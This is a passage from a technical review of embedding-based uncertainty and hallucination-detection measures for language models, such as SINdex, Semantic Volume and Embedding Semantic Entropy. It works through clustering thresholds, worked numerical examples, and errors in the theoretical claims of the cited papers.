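| Radial dispersion | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Semantic Volume | −204.9 | −159.8 | −181.3 | −4.5 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.15 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 2.30 |
| Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy | 1.30 | 1.78 | 2.04 | 2.30 |
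| Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | −3.30 | −3.15 | −3.08 | −2.87 |

Semantic Volume is the only measure in the table that ranks the set with eight London answers as more uncertain than the even split. That set has three distinct embeddings and therefore seven zero eigenvalues, while the even split has two distinct embeddings and eight zero eigenvalues. Each zero eigenvalue contributes −23, which outweighs everything else, so the score depends mostly on the number of distinct answers. This effect is weaker when real answers repeat a meaning in different words, because the eigenvalues are then small instead of zero. PCA can also change the result.

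How much this matters depends on how often a model repeats itself word for word. Li, Yu and colleagues report that exact repeats were rare in their samples. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of the hallucinations. For these hallucinations, every measure in the table has its lowest possible value. The difference between the two findings may come partly from the sampling temperature, which was 0.8 in the fine-tuning experiments and 1 in those on Semantic Volume.

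## Entropy over groups formed from embeddings

Some methods group the sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, but use the distance between their embeddings to form the groups. They then compute the entropy over the groups, so they need an encoder but no entailment model. The groups are easier to inspect than an average similarity because a user can read the answers in each one. However, someone has to choose how close two answers must be to count as the same, because an encoder gives only distances and not the label that an entailment model gives each pair.

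### How the threshold changes the entropy

These methods usually measure cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, and often group answers by average-linkage clustering. The clustering starts with every answer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, until the smallest average distance between groups is above a chosen threshold.

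Suppose a model answers the question about the UK's biggest city ten times. Four answers are "London", three are "The biggest city is London", two are "Birmingham" and one is "Manchester". Assume the cosine similarity is 0.90 between the two London wordings, 0.75 between "Birmingham" and "Manchester", and 0.60 between either London wording and either of the other cities. Grouping by meaning gives groups of seven, two and one, with an entropy of 0.80. The table shows the groups that average linkage forms at four thresholds. Its last column uses the SINdex formula, explained below.

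| Distance threshold | Group sizes | Entropy | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.20 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | 7, 3 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |

The strictest threshold puts the two ways of naming London in separate groups, which is the mistake semantic entropy was meant to prevent. A threshold of 0.30 merges Birmingham with Manchester. At 0.45, all ten answers form one group and the entropy is zero, although three name the wrong city.

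For some questions, no threshold groups the answers correctly. An encoder may, for example, place "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" closer together than two wordings of the correct answer. A threshold loose enough to merge the two wordings would then also merge the wrong answer with the right one.

### SINdex

Abdaljalil and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, put the question in front of each answer and embed the combined text with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder. They describe average-linkage clustering with a distance threshold of 0.05, so two groups merge only if their members have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. They then multiply each group's share of the answers by the average similarity within the group:

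$$p'_k=\frac{m_k}{M}\,\bar c_k,\qquad SINdex(x)=-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of answers in group *k*, and $\bar c_k$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers in that group. The adjustment is meant to distinguish tight groups from loose ones. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) applies the same formula to the final answers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

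At a threshold of 0.05, the adjustment changes scores little. Average linkage keeps the average similarity within each group at or above 0.95, so no share falls by more than 5%, and ten answers in a single group can score at most 0.05. The adjustment has more effect at loose thresholds, but it does not make up for a bad grouping. In the last row of the table, it raises the score from 0 to 0.20, still far below the 0.80 that the correct groups would give.

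The adjusted shares no longer add up to 1, so the score is not strictly an entropy. Lowering a share can lower the score, because −*p* log *p* is largest when *p* is about 0.37 and shrinks as *p* falls below that. In the third row of the table, the London group's share drops from 0.70 to 0.66, which raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.27. The share of the group with Birmingham and Manchester drops from 0.30 to 0.25, which lowers that group's contribution from 0.36 to 0.35.

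The formula is undefined for a group with a single answer, since there are no pairs to average. The table uses a similarity of 1 for such groups, which leaves their share unchanged. Setting it to 0 would remove the group from the score, so ten completely different answers would score 0 instead of 2.30, the same as ten identical ones.

The pseudocode for SINdex also differs from the text, which describes repeatedly merging the closest groups. The pseudocode instead goes through the answers once, adding each one to an existing group or starting a new group, so the result depends on the order of the answers.

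For example, suppose eight answers are identical, answer B is 0.02 away from them, and answer A is 0.045 away from B and 0.10 away from the eight. Average linkage merges B with the eight and leaves A alone, for an entropy of 0.33. If a single pass starts with A, then B, it groups them together. The eight identical answers are then too far away to join, whether the pass compares them with the group's first member, A, or with the average of its members, so they form their own group and the entropy is 0.50.

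### Embedding Semantic Entropy

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) chooses the number of groups separately for each question. The method writes each question and answer in a fixed format ("Context: … Answer: …"), converts the text to lower case and removes articles. It then embeds the text with a version of SimCSE, an encoder trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together and other sentences far apart, and scales each embedding to length 1.

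If the embeddings are practically identical, the answers form one group and the entropy is zero. Otherwise, the method tries every number of groups from two up to ten or the number of answers, whichever is smaller. For each number *K*, the K-medoids algorithm picks *K* answers as representatives (medoids) and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. It tries to minimize the total distance between the answers and their medoids. Since each medoid is a real answer, a user can read it as an example of its group.

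Three rules then decide between the candidate groupings:

- **Compactness limit.** For each group, the method computes the average Euclidean distance between its answers and the medoid. It rejects the whole grouping if this average is above a limit τ in any group.
- **Davies–Bouldin index.** This index compares the spread within groups with the distance between them:

$$DB=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\ne i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

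$S_i$ is the spread of group *i*, and $M_{ij}$ is the distance between groups *i* and *j*. For each group, the formula finds the other group from which it is least clearly separated. A lower index is better. The method uses an elbow rule to check whether adding another group still improves the index. It divides the latest change in the index by the change before it, and keeps the previous number of groups if this ratio is below a limit γ. For example, if the index is 0.60 for two groups, 0.30 for three and 0.27 for four, the ratio is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1, so with γ = 0.25 the method chooses three groups. If it finds no elbow, it takes the grouping with the lowest index.

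The ten answers about the UK's biggest city show how these rules can go wrong. With two groups, K-medoids separates London from the other cities, and the index is 0.48. With three groups, it separates the two London wordings instead of separating Birmingham from Manchester, and the index is 0.26. It does so because three answers with the second London wording add more to the total distance than a single Manchester answer does, so the correct grouping into seven, two and one is never a candidate. With four groups, every group consists of identical answers and the index is zero. The ratio of the two drops in the index is 1.2, so there is no elbow, and the method chooses four groups.

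The procedure also cannot form a single group unless the embeddings are nearly identical. If five answers read "London" and five read "It is London", it has to form at least two groups. If it forms two equally probable groups, the entropy is 0.69, the same as for an even split between London and Birmingham.

At the other extreme, Raveendran and colleagues exclude groupings in which every answer stands alone. A one-answer group has no spread, so such a grouping would always have a perfect index of zero. At least two of ten different answers must therefore share a group. With nine groups, one group contains two answers, and their average distance to the medoid is half the distance between them. These two answers need a cosine similarity of at least 0.875 to meet a compactness limit of 0.25, and at least 0.98 to meet a limit of 0.10. If all the answers are farther apart than that, the method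 rejects every grouping with nine groups. It may then have no valid grouping for the questions on which the model's answers differ most, and the published description gives no rule for this case.

Once the groups are fixed, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups, so it needs token probabilities as well as text. Unlike the method of Farquhar and colleagues, it does not normalise the probabilities for length, so longer answers tend to get less weight.

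Raveendran and colleagues choose τ and γ separately for each model and dataset pair, using answers labeled for correctness. The chosen compactness limits averaged 0.11 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.23 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The average elbow limit ranged from 0.21 on BioASQ (biomedical questions) to 0.39 on Natural Questions (real Google queries). The method replaces a single distance threshold with two settings, and their best values still depend on the model and the questions.

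### Partial membership in groups

With a fixed threshold, an answer near the boundary between two groups counts fully towards one of them. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, instead let every answer belong partly to every group. They embed the answers with MiniLM, without the question, and form groups by average linkage with a distance threshold of 0.35. The membership of answer *i* in group *k* depends on its similarity to the group's centroid $c_k$:

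$$a_{ik}=\frac{1+\cos(e_i,c_k)}{2},\qquad s_{ik}=\frac{a_{ik}}{\sum_{l}a_{il}}$$

The weight of group *k* is the average of $s_{ik}$ over all the answers. The base score *u* is the entropy of these weights divided by log *K*, the maximum entropy for *K* groups, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If there is only one group, the score is 0.

These memberships are very soft. Suppose an answer is at the centre of one of two groups and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the other group's centroid. Its memberships $a_{ik}$ are 1 and 0.75, which rescale to 57% and 43%. In the example with ten UK answers, a threshold of 0.35 gives groups of seven and three. Their weights are 0.52 and 0.48, so the base score is 0.999, almost the same as for an even split.

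Karimi and colleagues introduce the method with an example that does not match these formulas. In it, a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine answers and Canberra in one. The paper gives the groups weights of 0.87 and 0.13 and a base score of 0.55. The formulas produce those weights only if the embeddings of the two groups have a cosine similarity of about −0.92, meaning they point in nearly opposite directions. At a more plausible similarity of 0.5, the weights would be 0.56 and 0.44 and the base score 0.99. Even at a similarity of 0, the base score would be about 0.95, so in practice it mostly shows whether there is more than one group.

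The word "adaptive" in the method's name refers to the next step, which raises the base score when the groups look unreliable. It multiplies the odds *u*/(1 − *u*) by a factor λ between 1 and 2. Five quantities with equal weight determine this factor:

- the base score itself;
- the distance of the most typical answer in the largest group from that group's centroid;
- the spread of the largest group;
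- how few answers the largest group has;
- how far the base score is below a reference value.

In the Australian example, this raises the score from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cutoff of 0.58, so the system declines to answer instead of returning "Sydney". However, if all the answers fall into one group, the score is zero, and multiplying the odds leaves it at zero however loose the group is. The adjustment therefore can't help when the model repeats an error, or when the threshold is so loose that it merges different answers.

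The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of labelled examples to give a guarantee about new ones. Karimi and colleagues set the cutoff so that a chosen fraction of the correctly answered questions, such as 90%, score below it. Their theorem guarantees that the system accepts at least that fraction of the questions it answers correctly. They describe this in the abstract as a bound on the error rate among accepted answers, but a system that accepted every answer would meet the guarantee even if most of its answers were wrong.

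### Entailment groups scored by similarity

It is also possible to keep the entailment model for the grouping and use vectors only for the score. Joo and Cho (2025), in *Cleanse*, group the answers by two-way entailment with a model of 184 million parameters. They then represent each answer by the answering model's hidden state for its last token at the middle layer, as EigenScore does. The score is the share of the total similarity that comes from pairs within the same group:

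$$Cleanse(x)=\frac{\sum_{i<j,\ \text{same group}}\cos(h_i,h_j)}{\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state for answer *i*. Unlike entropy, the score is higher when the answers are more consistent. In an illustration by Joo and Cho, a set of answers with few groups scores 0.947 and a set with more groups scores 0.409. Ten answers that all agree score 1, and ten that all disagree score 0. Like EigenScore, the method does not work with models available only through an API.

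Cleanse penalizes similarity between groups, so its consistency score falls as the groups become more alike. Suppose there are two groups of five answers, and the answers within each group have identical vectors. If the two groups have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the score is 20/(20 + 12.5) = 0.62. If their similarity is 0.9, the score drops to 0.47. If the two groups' vectors are at right angles, the penalty is zero and the score is 1, the same as for complete agreement. A split between "1998" and "1 October 1998" could therefore look more uncertain than one between "Portugal" and "Japan", although graded similarity was supposed to make splits between similar answers look less uncertain.

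This matters less if all the hidden states have similar cosines with each other. The score is then close to the fraction of pairs that fall within a group (20 of 45, or 0.44, for an even split), and most of the information comes from the entailment model.

Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024) describe another method in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*. They say in the introduction that they group answers by embedding-based similarity, but their algorithm measures similarity by entailment. It uses DeBERTa to estimate the probability that each answer entails the other, and takes the higher of the two probabilities. They chose the higher one because requiring entailment in both directions would separate "Paris" from a longer answer that names Paris and adds facts about its history. The same choice could merge "London is in the UK" with "London is the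 biggest city in the UK", since the second sentence entails the first.

Kaur and colleagues let both the number of groups and the threshold for joining one vary. They compare each new answer with every member of each existing group and average the scores within each group. Starting a new group has a score of α/(α + *K*), where *K* is the current number of groups and α = 0.5. The answer goes wherever the score is highest. With one existing group, an answer needs an average above 0.33 to join it, but with four groups an average above 0.11 is enough. New groups therefore become harder to start as their number grows, and the order of the answers can affect the result.

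### Choosing a threshold in practice

Distance thresholds are not directly comparable across encoders and input formats. SINdex uses 0.05 and Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy uses 0.35, although both use MiniLM. The difference is probably due partly to SINdex placing the same question before each answer. McCabe and colleagues used a threshold of 0.075 with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that can group two distant answers if a chain of close neighbours connects them.

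Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, used three models that answer questions about medical images to test the effect of embedding the question with the answer. They argue that including the question helps with very short answers such as "yes" or "polyp" but makes the embeddings of longer answers harder to tell apart. Their results only partly support this. On both datasets, including the question with one-sentence answers lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy over embedding groups for Qwen2.5-VL but raised it for the other two models.

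The choice of threshold can greatly affect the final score. Karimi and colleagues tried five distance thresholds and got the highest AUROC, 0.83, at 0.35. It fell to 0.72 at a threshold of 0.10 and to 0.65 at 0.70. They attribute the drop at 0.10 to paraphrases being put in separate groups, and the drop at 0.70 to contradictory answers being put in the same group.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested similarity thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on seven models. Its method turns the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question and uses the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, instead of computing an entropy. With an OpenAI encoder, the best threshold for answers from Qwen2.5-14B was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on Natural Questions. For answers from Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. The best threshold therefore depended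 on both the questions and the model that answered them, even with the same encoder.

Cao and colleagues also used K-means, a relative of K-medoids, to form two, three or four groups for every question. This was always worse than the best threshold, with either of the two sentence encoders they tested. A fixed number of groups splits the answers even when they all agree.

They also tried the answering model's own hidden states as embeddings. For both Gemma models, all four thresholds gave the same AUROC to three decimal places. The likely reason is that even unrelated answers had a cosine similarity above 0.8, so every threshold put all the answers in one group.

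## Mathematical evidence on what the measures respond to

Even if the encoder captured meaning perfectly, the measures would differ in which questions they rank as most uncertain. Suppose that answers with the same meaning have identical embeddings of length 1 and that embeddings of different meanings are at right angles. The cosine similarity of two answers is then 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Real encoders are not this accurate, but the assumption separates the effect of each formula from the effect of encoder errors.

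### The measures with a perfect encoder

Let group *k* contain $m_k$ of the *M* answers, a share of $p_k=m_k/M$. Only pairs within a group add to the average cosine similarity, so Semantic Embedding Uncertainty becomes

$$SEU=1-\frac{\sum_k m_k(m_k-1)}{M(M-1)}=\frac{M}{M-1}\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

For five London and five Birmingham answers, the squared shares add up to 0.50 and the score is 0.56. For eight London answers and one each for two other cities, the squared shares add up to 0.66 and the score is 0.38. As with the earlier embeddings, the score separates the two sets more clearly than discrete semantic entropy does.

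The two measures can also rank sets of answers differently. If seven answers agree and the other three each differ from all the rest, discrete semantic entropy is 0.94, well above its value for the even split, while Semantic Embedding Uncertainty is 0.53, slightly below its own. Squaring the shares makes small ones almost negligible, whereas the logarithm in entropy gives rare answers a lot of weight.

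Neither order is right in general. Suppose each answer's probability of being correct equals its share of the sample. The leading answer would then be right 50% of the time in the even split and 70% of the time in the set with seven matching answers, so the average cosine would order these two sets better. But the average cosine gives 0.67 for a set with six matching answers and four different ones, which is higher than its score for the even split, even though the leading answer would be right 60% of the time. Under this assumption, the best uncertainty score would be one minus the largest share, and neither measure follows that exactly.

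The average cosine has a statistical advantage over discrete semantic entropy. With a perfect encoder, it is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two new answers differ in meaning. If a model names London and Birmingham with equal probability, the score averages 0.5 at any sample size. Discrete semantic entropy averages 0.64 over samples of ten, below its true value of 0.69.

An entropy computed from embeddings can also match discrete semantic entropy exactly. With a perfect encoder, the Gram matrix of cosine similarities consists of a block of ones for each group and zeros elsewhere. A block for $m_k$ answers has one nonzero eigenvalue, $m_k$. Dividing the matrix by *M* turns these eigenvalues into the shares $p_k$, so its von Neumann entropy is

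$$-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is discrete semantic entropy.

The table compares the measures for three sets of ten answers. It uses the same settings as the earlier table, including *t* = 0.3 for Kernel Language Entropy and τ = 1 for Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy.

| Measure | Eight, one and one | Five and five | Seven and three different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
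| Von Neumann entropy of the Gram matrix | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Semantic Embedding Uncertainty | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Radial dispersion | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | −3.03 | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Semantic Volume | −159.1 | −181.0 | −136.2 |

### Semantic Volume mainly counts meanings

Semantic Volume is again the only measure that scores the even split below the set with eight London answers. With *K* different meanings and the usual constant of 10⁻¹⁰, the score is very nearly

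$$SV\approx\sum_k\log m_k-23\,(M-K).$$

For ten answers, the sum of the logarithms is at most 3.6, while each additional meaning raises the score by about 23. Sets with more meanings therefore always score higher, and group sizes affect the ranking only among sets with the same number of meanings. For example, the set with eight London answers has three meanings and scores 2.1 − 161.2 = −159.1, which is higher than the even split, which has two meanings and scores 3.2 − 184.2 = −181.0.

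The constant would have to exceed 1, ten billion times its actual value, for these two sets to swap places.

Real answers with the same meaning usually differ a little in wording. If all pairs within a group have a cosine similarity of *c*, each repeat contributes log(1 − *c*) instead of −23. At *c* = 0.95 this is −3.0, and the scores become −20.8 for the even split and −18.9 for the other set. The gap is much smaller, but the order is still reversed. If answers with different meanings have orthogonal embeddings, the order changes only when *c* is below 0.5, and answers in the same group would then hardly look alike.

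Near-duplicates also make the score sensitive to wording. Ten paraphrases of one answer with pairwise similarities of 0.8 score −12.4, which indicates more uncertainty than the even split's −20.8. Semantic Embedding Uncertainty gives the opposite order, with 0.20 for the paraphrases and 0.58 for the split.

The effect of PCA depends on how many dimensions it keeps and which answers it is fitted to. The pseudocode by Li and colleagues applies it separately to each question. PCA normally subtracts the average vector first, which removes one nonzero eigenvalue from each set. If it keeps all the remaining directions, the even split scores −205.6 and the other set scores −183.3, so the order is still reversed. Keeping only one direction would correct the order, because each set would then have one nonzero eigenvalue, 5 for the even split and 2.4 for the other. But the main experiments kept 20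 dimensions for 20 answers, so PCA fitted to each question could not limit the number of nonzero eigenvalues in this way.

PCA fitted to all questions together could have a larger effect, since it discards any difference between answers that lies outside the directions it keeps. This could remove differences in meaning as well as wording. Li and colleagues found that the reduced vectors worked better than the originals and that the best number of dimensions depended on the task.

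Counting meanings can be a reasonable way to detect errors. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven measures by how well they detected wrong answers from five models. The number of entailment groups ranked about level with discrete semantic entropy. Two estimates of the number of meanings, one of which allows for meanings missing from the sample, ranked higher. The reversed order therefore shows that Semantic Volume is not a smoother version of semantic entropy, but not that it predicts errors poorly.

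### When the other measures reduce to semantic entropy

Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy does reduce to discrete semantic entropy for a particular similarity function. In their proof, Nguyen and colleagues set

$$f(s_i,s_j)=\begin{cases}\tau\log(1/M)&\text{if the answers are in the same group}\\-\infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The term exp(*f*/τ) is then 1/*M* for two answers in the same group and zero for any other pair. For an answer in group *k*, these terms add up to $m_k/M$. Averaging the negative logarithm over all the answers gives

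$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_k m_k\log\frac{m_k}{M}=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

A second proof adds length-normalised probabilities to *f* and recovers the weighted version of semantic entropy.

Neither proof uses an encoder, because *f* already contains the correct groups. Cosine similarity can't reach minus infinity, so unrelated answers always add something to the sum, and the amount depends on τ. With a perfect encoder and τ = 0.1, an answer with the same meaning counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a different meaning, and the score equals discrete semantic entropy plus a constant to within 0.001. With τ = 1, the ratio is only 2.7. McCabe and colleagues used word overlap and τ = 1, which they describe as the best setting reported for the measure. That setting is far from the limit in the proof.

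Kernel Language Entropy has a similar gap. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their method can recover semantic entropy with a suitable kernel, such as the Gram matrix above. The heat kernel also approaches semantic entropy at large *t*, provided no heat flows between groups. At *t* = 0.3, the heat has not spread evenly within each group, so the result is higher than semantic entropy. The ranking also changes. In the table, the even split has higher Kernel Language Entropy but lower semantic entropy than the set with seven matching answers.

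McCabe and colleagues make this point about both measures. The settings that recover semantic entropy are not necessarily those used in experiments.

Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy is also close to an older idea. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024), a paper on language processing, draws on work by Leinster and Cobbold to define an entropy that takes account of similarity between outcomes:

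$$H_z=-\sum_i p_i\log\sum_j p_j\,z_{ij}$$

The similarity $z_{ij}$ ranges from 0 for completely different outcomes to 1 for equivalent ones. If $z_{ij}$ is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for all others, the formula gives ordinary entropy. If each answer has a probability of 1/*M* and $z_{ij}=\exp((\cos(e_i,e_j)-1)/\tau)$, the formula gives a score that differs from Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy with cosine similarity only by a constant.

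Similarity between groups can only lower this entropy, because it increases the sum inside the logarithm. The reduction is the same whether the similar answers are all correct or only one is.

### The normal distribution behind Semantic Volume

Li and colleagues support Semantic Volume with a different theorem. They assume that the embeddings $x_i$ of the sampled answers, before scaling to length 1, follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar x$ and covariance matrix Σ. The differential entropy is then ½ log det Σ plus a constant, as in the argument for EigenScore.

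According to the theorem, Semantic Volume corresponds to this entropy apart from a constant, so thresholds on the two would lead to the same decisions. In the extended version's proof, Li and colleagues replace the length of every vector with √Tr(Σ), where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances. This adds a term, *M* log(*M*/Tr(Σ)), which they drop as a constant.

But Σ differs from question to question, so the term is not constant. If every variance doubles in 20 dimensions, the differential entropy rises by 6.9. Under the approximation in the proof, scaling to length 1 removes this change, so Semantic Volume stays the same.

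The approximation also leaves out the mean, since the average squared length of the vectors is $\lVert\bar x\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$, not Tr(Σ) alone. If the answers are similar, the mean accounts for most of the length, and the dropped term may be nearly constant. The theorem is therefore more plausible for similar answers than for widely scattered ones, which an uncertainty measure most needs to detect.

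Another step is to treat the sample covariance as close to Σ. This requires many more answers than dimensions, but the main experiments had 20 of each. Across samples of 20 vectors from the same zero-mean normal distribution in 20 dimensions, the log-determinant has a standard deviation of about 3.4.

Li and colleagues tested whether the embeddings were normally distributed. They computed each vector's squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures its distance from the mean relative to the spread in each direction. For normally distributed vectors, these distances should follow a chi-square distribution, so they sorted the distances, compared them with the expected values, and counted an R² above 0.8 as a good match. The match was good for 90.5% of the sets of paraphrased questions and 71.4% of the sets of sampled answers.

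This support is fairly weak because sorted distances and sorted expected values both increase, so a linear fit between them tends to have a high R² even for other distributions. The test also becomes uninformative when there are as many dimensions as answers. With 20 distinct answers in 20 dimensions, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, and the usual substitute generally makes all 20 distances equal. Although the test is lenient, more than a quarter of the answer sets failed it.

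A normal distribution is also a poor description of a model that is undecided between a few meanings, because the model's answers would form separate clusters instead of one cloud. In the ideal case, each cluster is a single point, and the differential entropy is minus infinity however the answers are divided between the points. The version without PCA ranks the even split and the eight-one-one set in the opposite order from semantic entropy, which no increasing function of semantic entropy could do. For this version, that contradicts Li and colleagues' description of semantic entropy as a special case of their approach.

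The theoretical case for radial dispersion also has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed the measure, prove that it is never smaller than the mean squared distance from the centroid, and conclude that it keeps a monotonic connection to differential entropy. But a lower bound does not guarantee that the two measures rank sets of answers in the same order. With a perfect encoder, an even split between two answers and a set with six matching answers and four that all differ from one another both have a mean Euclidean distance of 0.71, but their mean squared distances are 0.50 and 0.60.

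When opposing clusters cancel out, the centroid is at the origin and every embedding is exactly 1 away from it in Euclidean distance, so the mean squared distance reaches its maximum of 1. Radial dispersion, which uses L1 distance, can still vary, but only because of how the vectors are oriented relative to the encoder's axes. This weakens the argument that it continues to respond to disagreement in such cases.

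### What generalising semantic entropy implies

A measure generalises semantic entropy if it can reproduce semantic entropy under some settings. With the best settings for a given dataset, the measure is then at least as accurate as semantic entropy on that dataset. But this does not tell a user which settings to choose, and it does not apply to fixed settings other than those in the proof.

Nikitin and colleagues also prove that their method is more expressive, meaning that it can distinguish some sets of answers that semantic entropy cannot. A measure can easily be made more expressive without becoming more accurate. For example, adding a multiple of the average answer length to semantic entropy produces a more expressive measure, which reduces to semantic entropy when the multiple is zero. Experiments are needed to show whether answer length or graded similarity helps to predict errors.

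In an illustration by Nikitin and colleagues, two models' answers are grouped by meaning into groups of the same sizes, but the second model's answers are more alike and include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace". Semantic entropy is the same for both models, while Kernel Language Entropy is lower for the second. The lower value is sensible if both names are good answers, but if the question has only one correct answer, it matters much less that the wrong name also belongs to a mathematician.

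Semantic entropy is only an indirect measure of correctness. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024), by Ilia and Aziz, describes a model with maximal semantic entropy whose answers are all adequate, and another with fairly low entropy whose most common answer is nonsense. McCabe and colleagues include a request to name a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. If a model correctly names ten different pieces, discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum, and the embedding measures in the table are too with a perfect encoder. A measure that reproduced semantic entropy more faithfully would not help with such questions.

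### The inequality claimed for SINdex

The theoretical argument in *SINdex* contains an error. The paper claims that replacing each group's share $p_k$ with the adjusted share $p'_k$, which also reflects the similarity within the group, never lowers the entropy:

$$H(p')\ge H(p)$$

Five pairs of answers are enough to disprove it. Each pair has a share of 0.2, so the ordinary entropy is log 5, or 1.61. If the similarity within each pair is 0.96, every adjusted share is 0.192 and the score is

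$$-5\times0.192\log 0.192=1.58.$$

The argument relies on Schur-concavity, the property that entropy does not fall when shares become more even. This property applies only to sets of shares with the same total, but in this example the original shares add up to 1 and the adjusted shares add up to 0.96.

If every group has the same average similarity *c*, the adjusted score is

$$H(p')=c\,H(p)-c\log c.$$

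At *c* = 0.96, the adjustment raises entropies below 0.98 and lowers those above it, so the paper is also wrong that greater similarity within groups always lowers the score. In the example with five pairs, increasing the similarity from 0.96 to 1 raises the score from 1.58 to 1.61.

The inequality also depends on the similarity assigned to groups that contain only one answer. If that similarity were 0, the inequality would fail by the largest possible amount for ten different answers.

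SINdex may still detect errors well, because at the paper's strict distance threshold the adjustment is small and mostly separates questions that would otherwise have equal or nearly equal entropies.

### How ties affect the AUROC

Discrete semantic entropy often gives equal scores because it depends only on the group sizes. Five answers allow seven combinations of group sizes: 5, 4-1, 3-2, 3-1-1, 2-2-1, 2-1-1-1 and 1-1-1-1-1. Each has a different entropy, which gives seven possible scores. Ten answers allow 42 combinations but only 39 different scores, because three pairs of combinations tie. For example, groups of 4, 3 and 3 have the same entropy as groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1.

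In practice, questions are likely to share a few common patterns, especially complete agreement. A tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half in the AUROC. If a proportion *q* of all such pairs are tied, and another measure puts a fraction *a* of them in the correct order without changing the other pairs, then

$$\text{change in AUROC}=q\,(a-0.5).$$

Suppose all ten answers agree in meaning for 60% of the questions that the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. These questions account for 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the pairs. If small differences between the embeddings put 70% of these pairs in the correct order, the AUROC rises by 0.024, and this improvement comes entirely from questions whose sampled answers agree in meaning.

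Such a gain can still be useful, because answers in the same group may differ in detail, or a model may vary its wording more when it is less sure. But it would not show that embeddings are better at recognising different meanings. With a perfect encoder, Semantic Embedding Uncertainty could take only 27 values for ten answers, fewer than discrete semantic entropy can. It takes many more in practice because real encoders give different embeddings to paraphrases and different similarities to different pairs of meanings.

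Breaking ties does not necessarily improve the AUROC. Weighting the groups by token probabilities gives different scores to many questions with the same group sizes, although complete agreement still scores zero. McCabe and colleagues found that this weighted version ranked about the same as discrete semantic entropy at detecting errors. On average, each group's probability weight was almost identical to its share of the sampled answers.

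To find out where an embedding measure's advantage comes from, one could calculate its AUROC separately for the pairs that discrete semantic entropy leaves tied. One could also break those ties with something simple, such as answer length, and see how much of the advantage remains.

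## Direct tests of whether embeddings recognise the same meaning

Encoders and entailment models both sometimes separate two wordings of the same answer, which makes a consistent model look uncertain, or treat different answers as equivalent, which hides real disagreement. Critics of entailment clustering mostly complain that it separates equivalent answers, while critics of embeddings complain that they place contradictory answers close together.

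It is best to measure these errors before computing an uncertainty score, because a good AUROC does not show that a method compared meanings correctly. Papers that propose embedding measures usually give only a few examples at this step.

### Equivalent answers that fail mutual entailment

Grewal and colleagues compared a DeBERTa entailment model with Sentence-BERT embeddings on three pairs of answers, including the ice example described earlier. The entailment model did not find that the two answers in any pair entailed each other.

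| Topic | First answer | Second answer | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of mitochondria | "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells." | "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body." | 0.974 |
| What mammals have in common | "Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur." | "All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair." | 0.927 |
| Heating ice | "Heating ice will eventually boil after becoming water." | "When ice is heated, it melts into water before boiling." | 0.893 |

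Grewal and colleagues attribute the first failure to the words "in the body", which make the second answer less general, and the mammal failure to the added examples and changes in wording. On a strict reading, the entailment model may be right in both cases, because a statement about cells in the body does not cover all cells, and "hair or fur" does not imply hair. If so, the problem would be the use of mutual entailment to test whether two answers agree, and a more accurate entailment model would not solve it.

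A strict distance threshold could fail on the same pairs. At the similarities in the table, SINdex's cutoff of 0.95 would merge the mitochondria answers and keep the other two pairs apart. SINdex uses a different encoder and adds the question, so its similarities would differ, but the example shows that answers with high similarity can still be put in separate clusters if they fall below the threshold.

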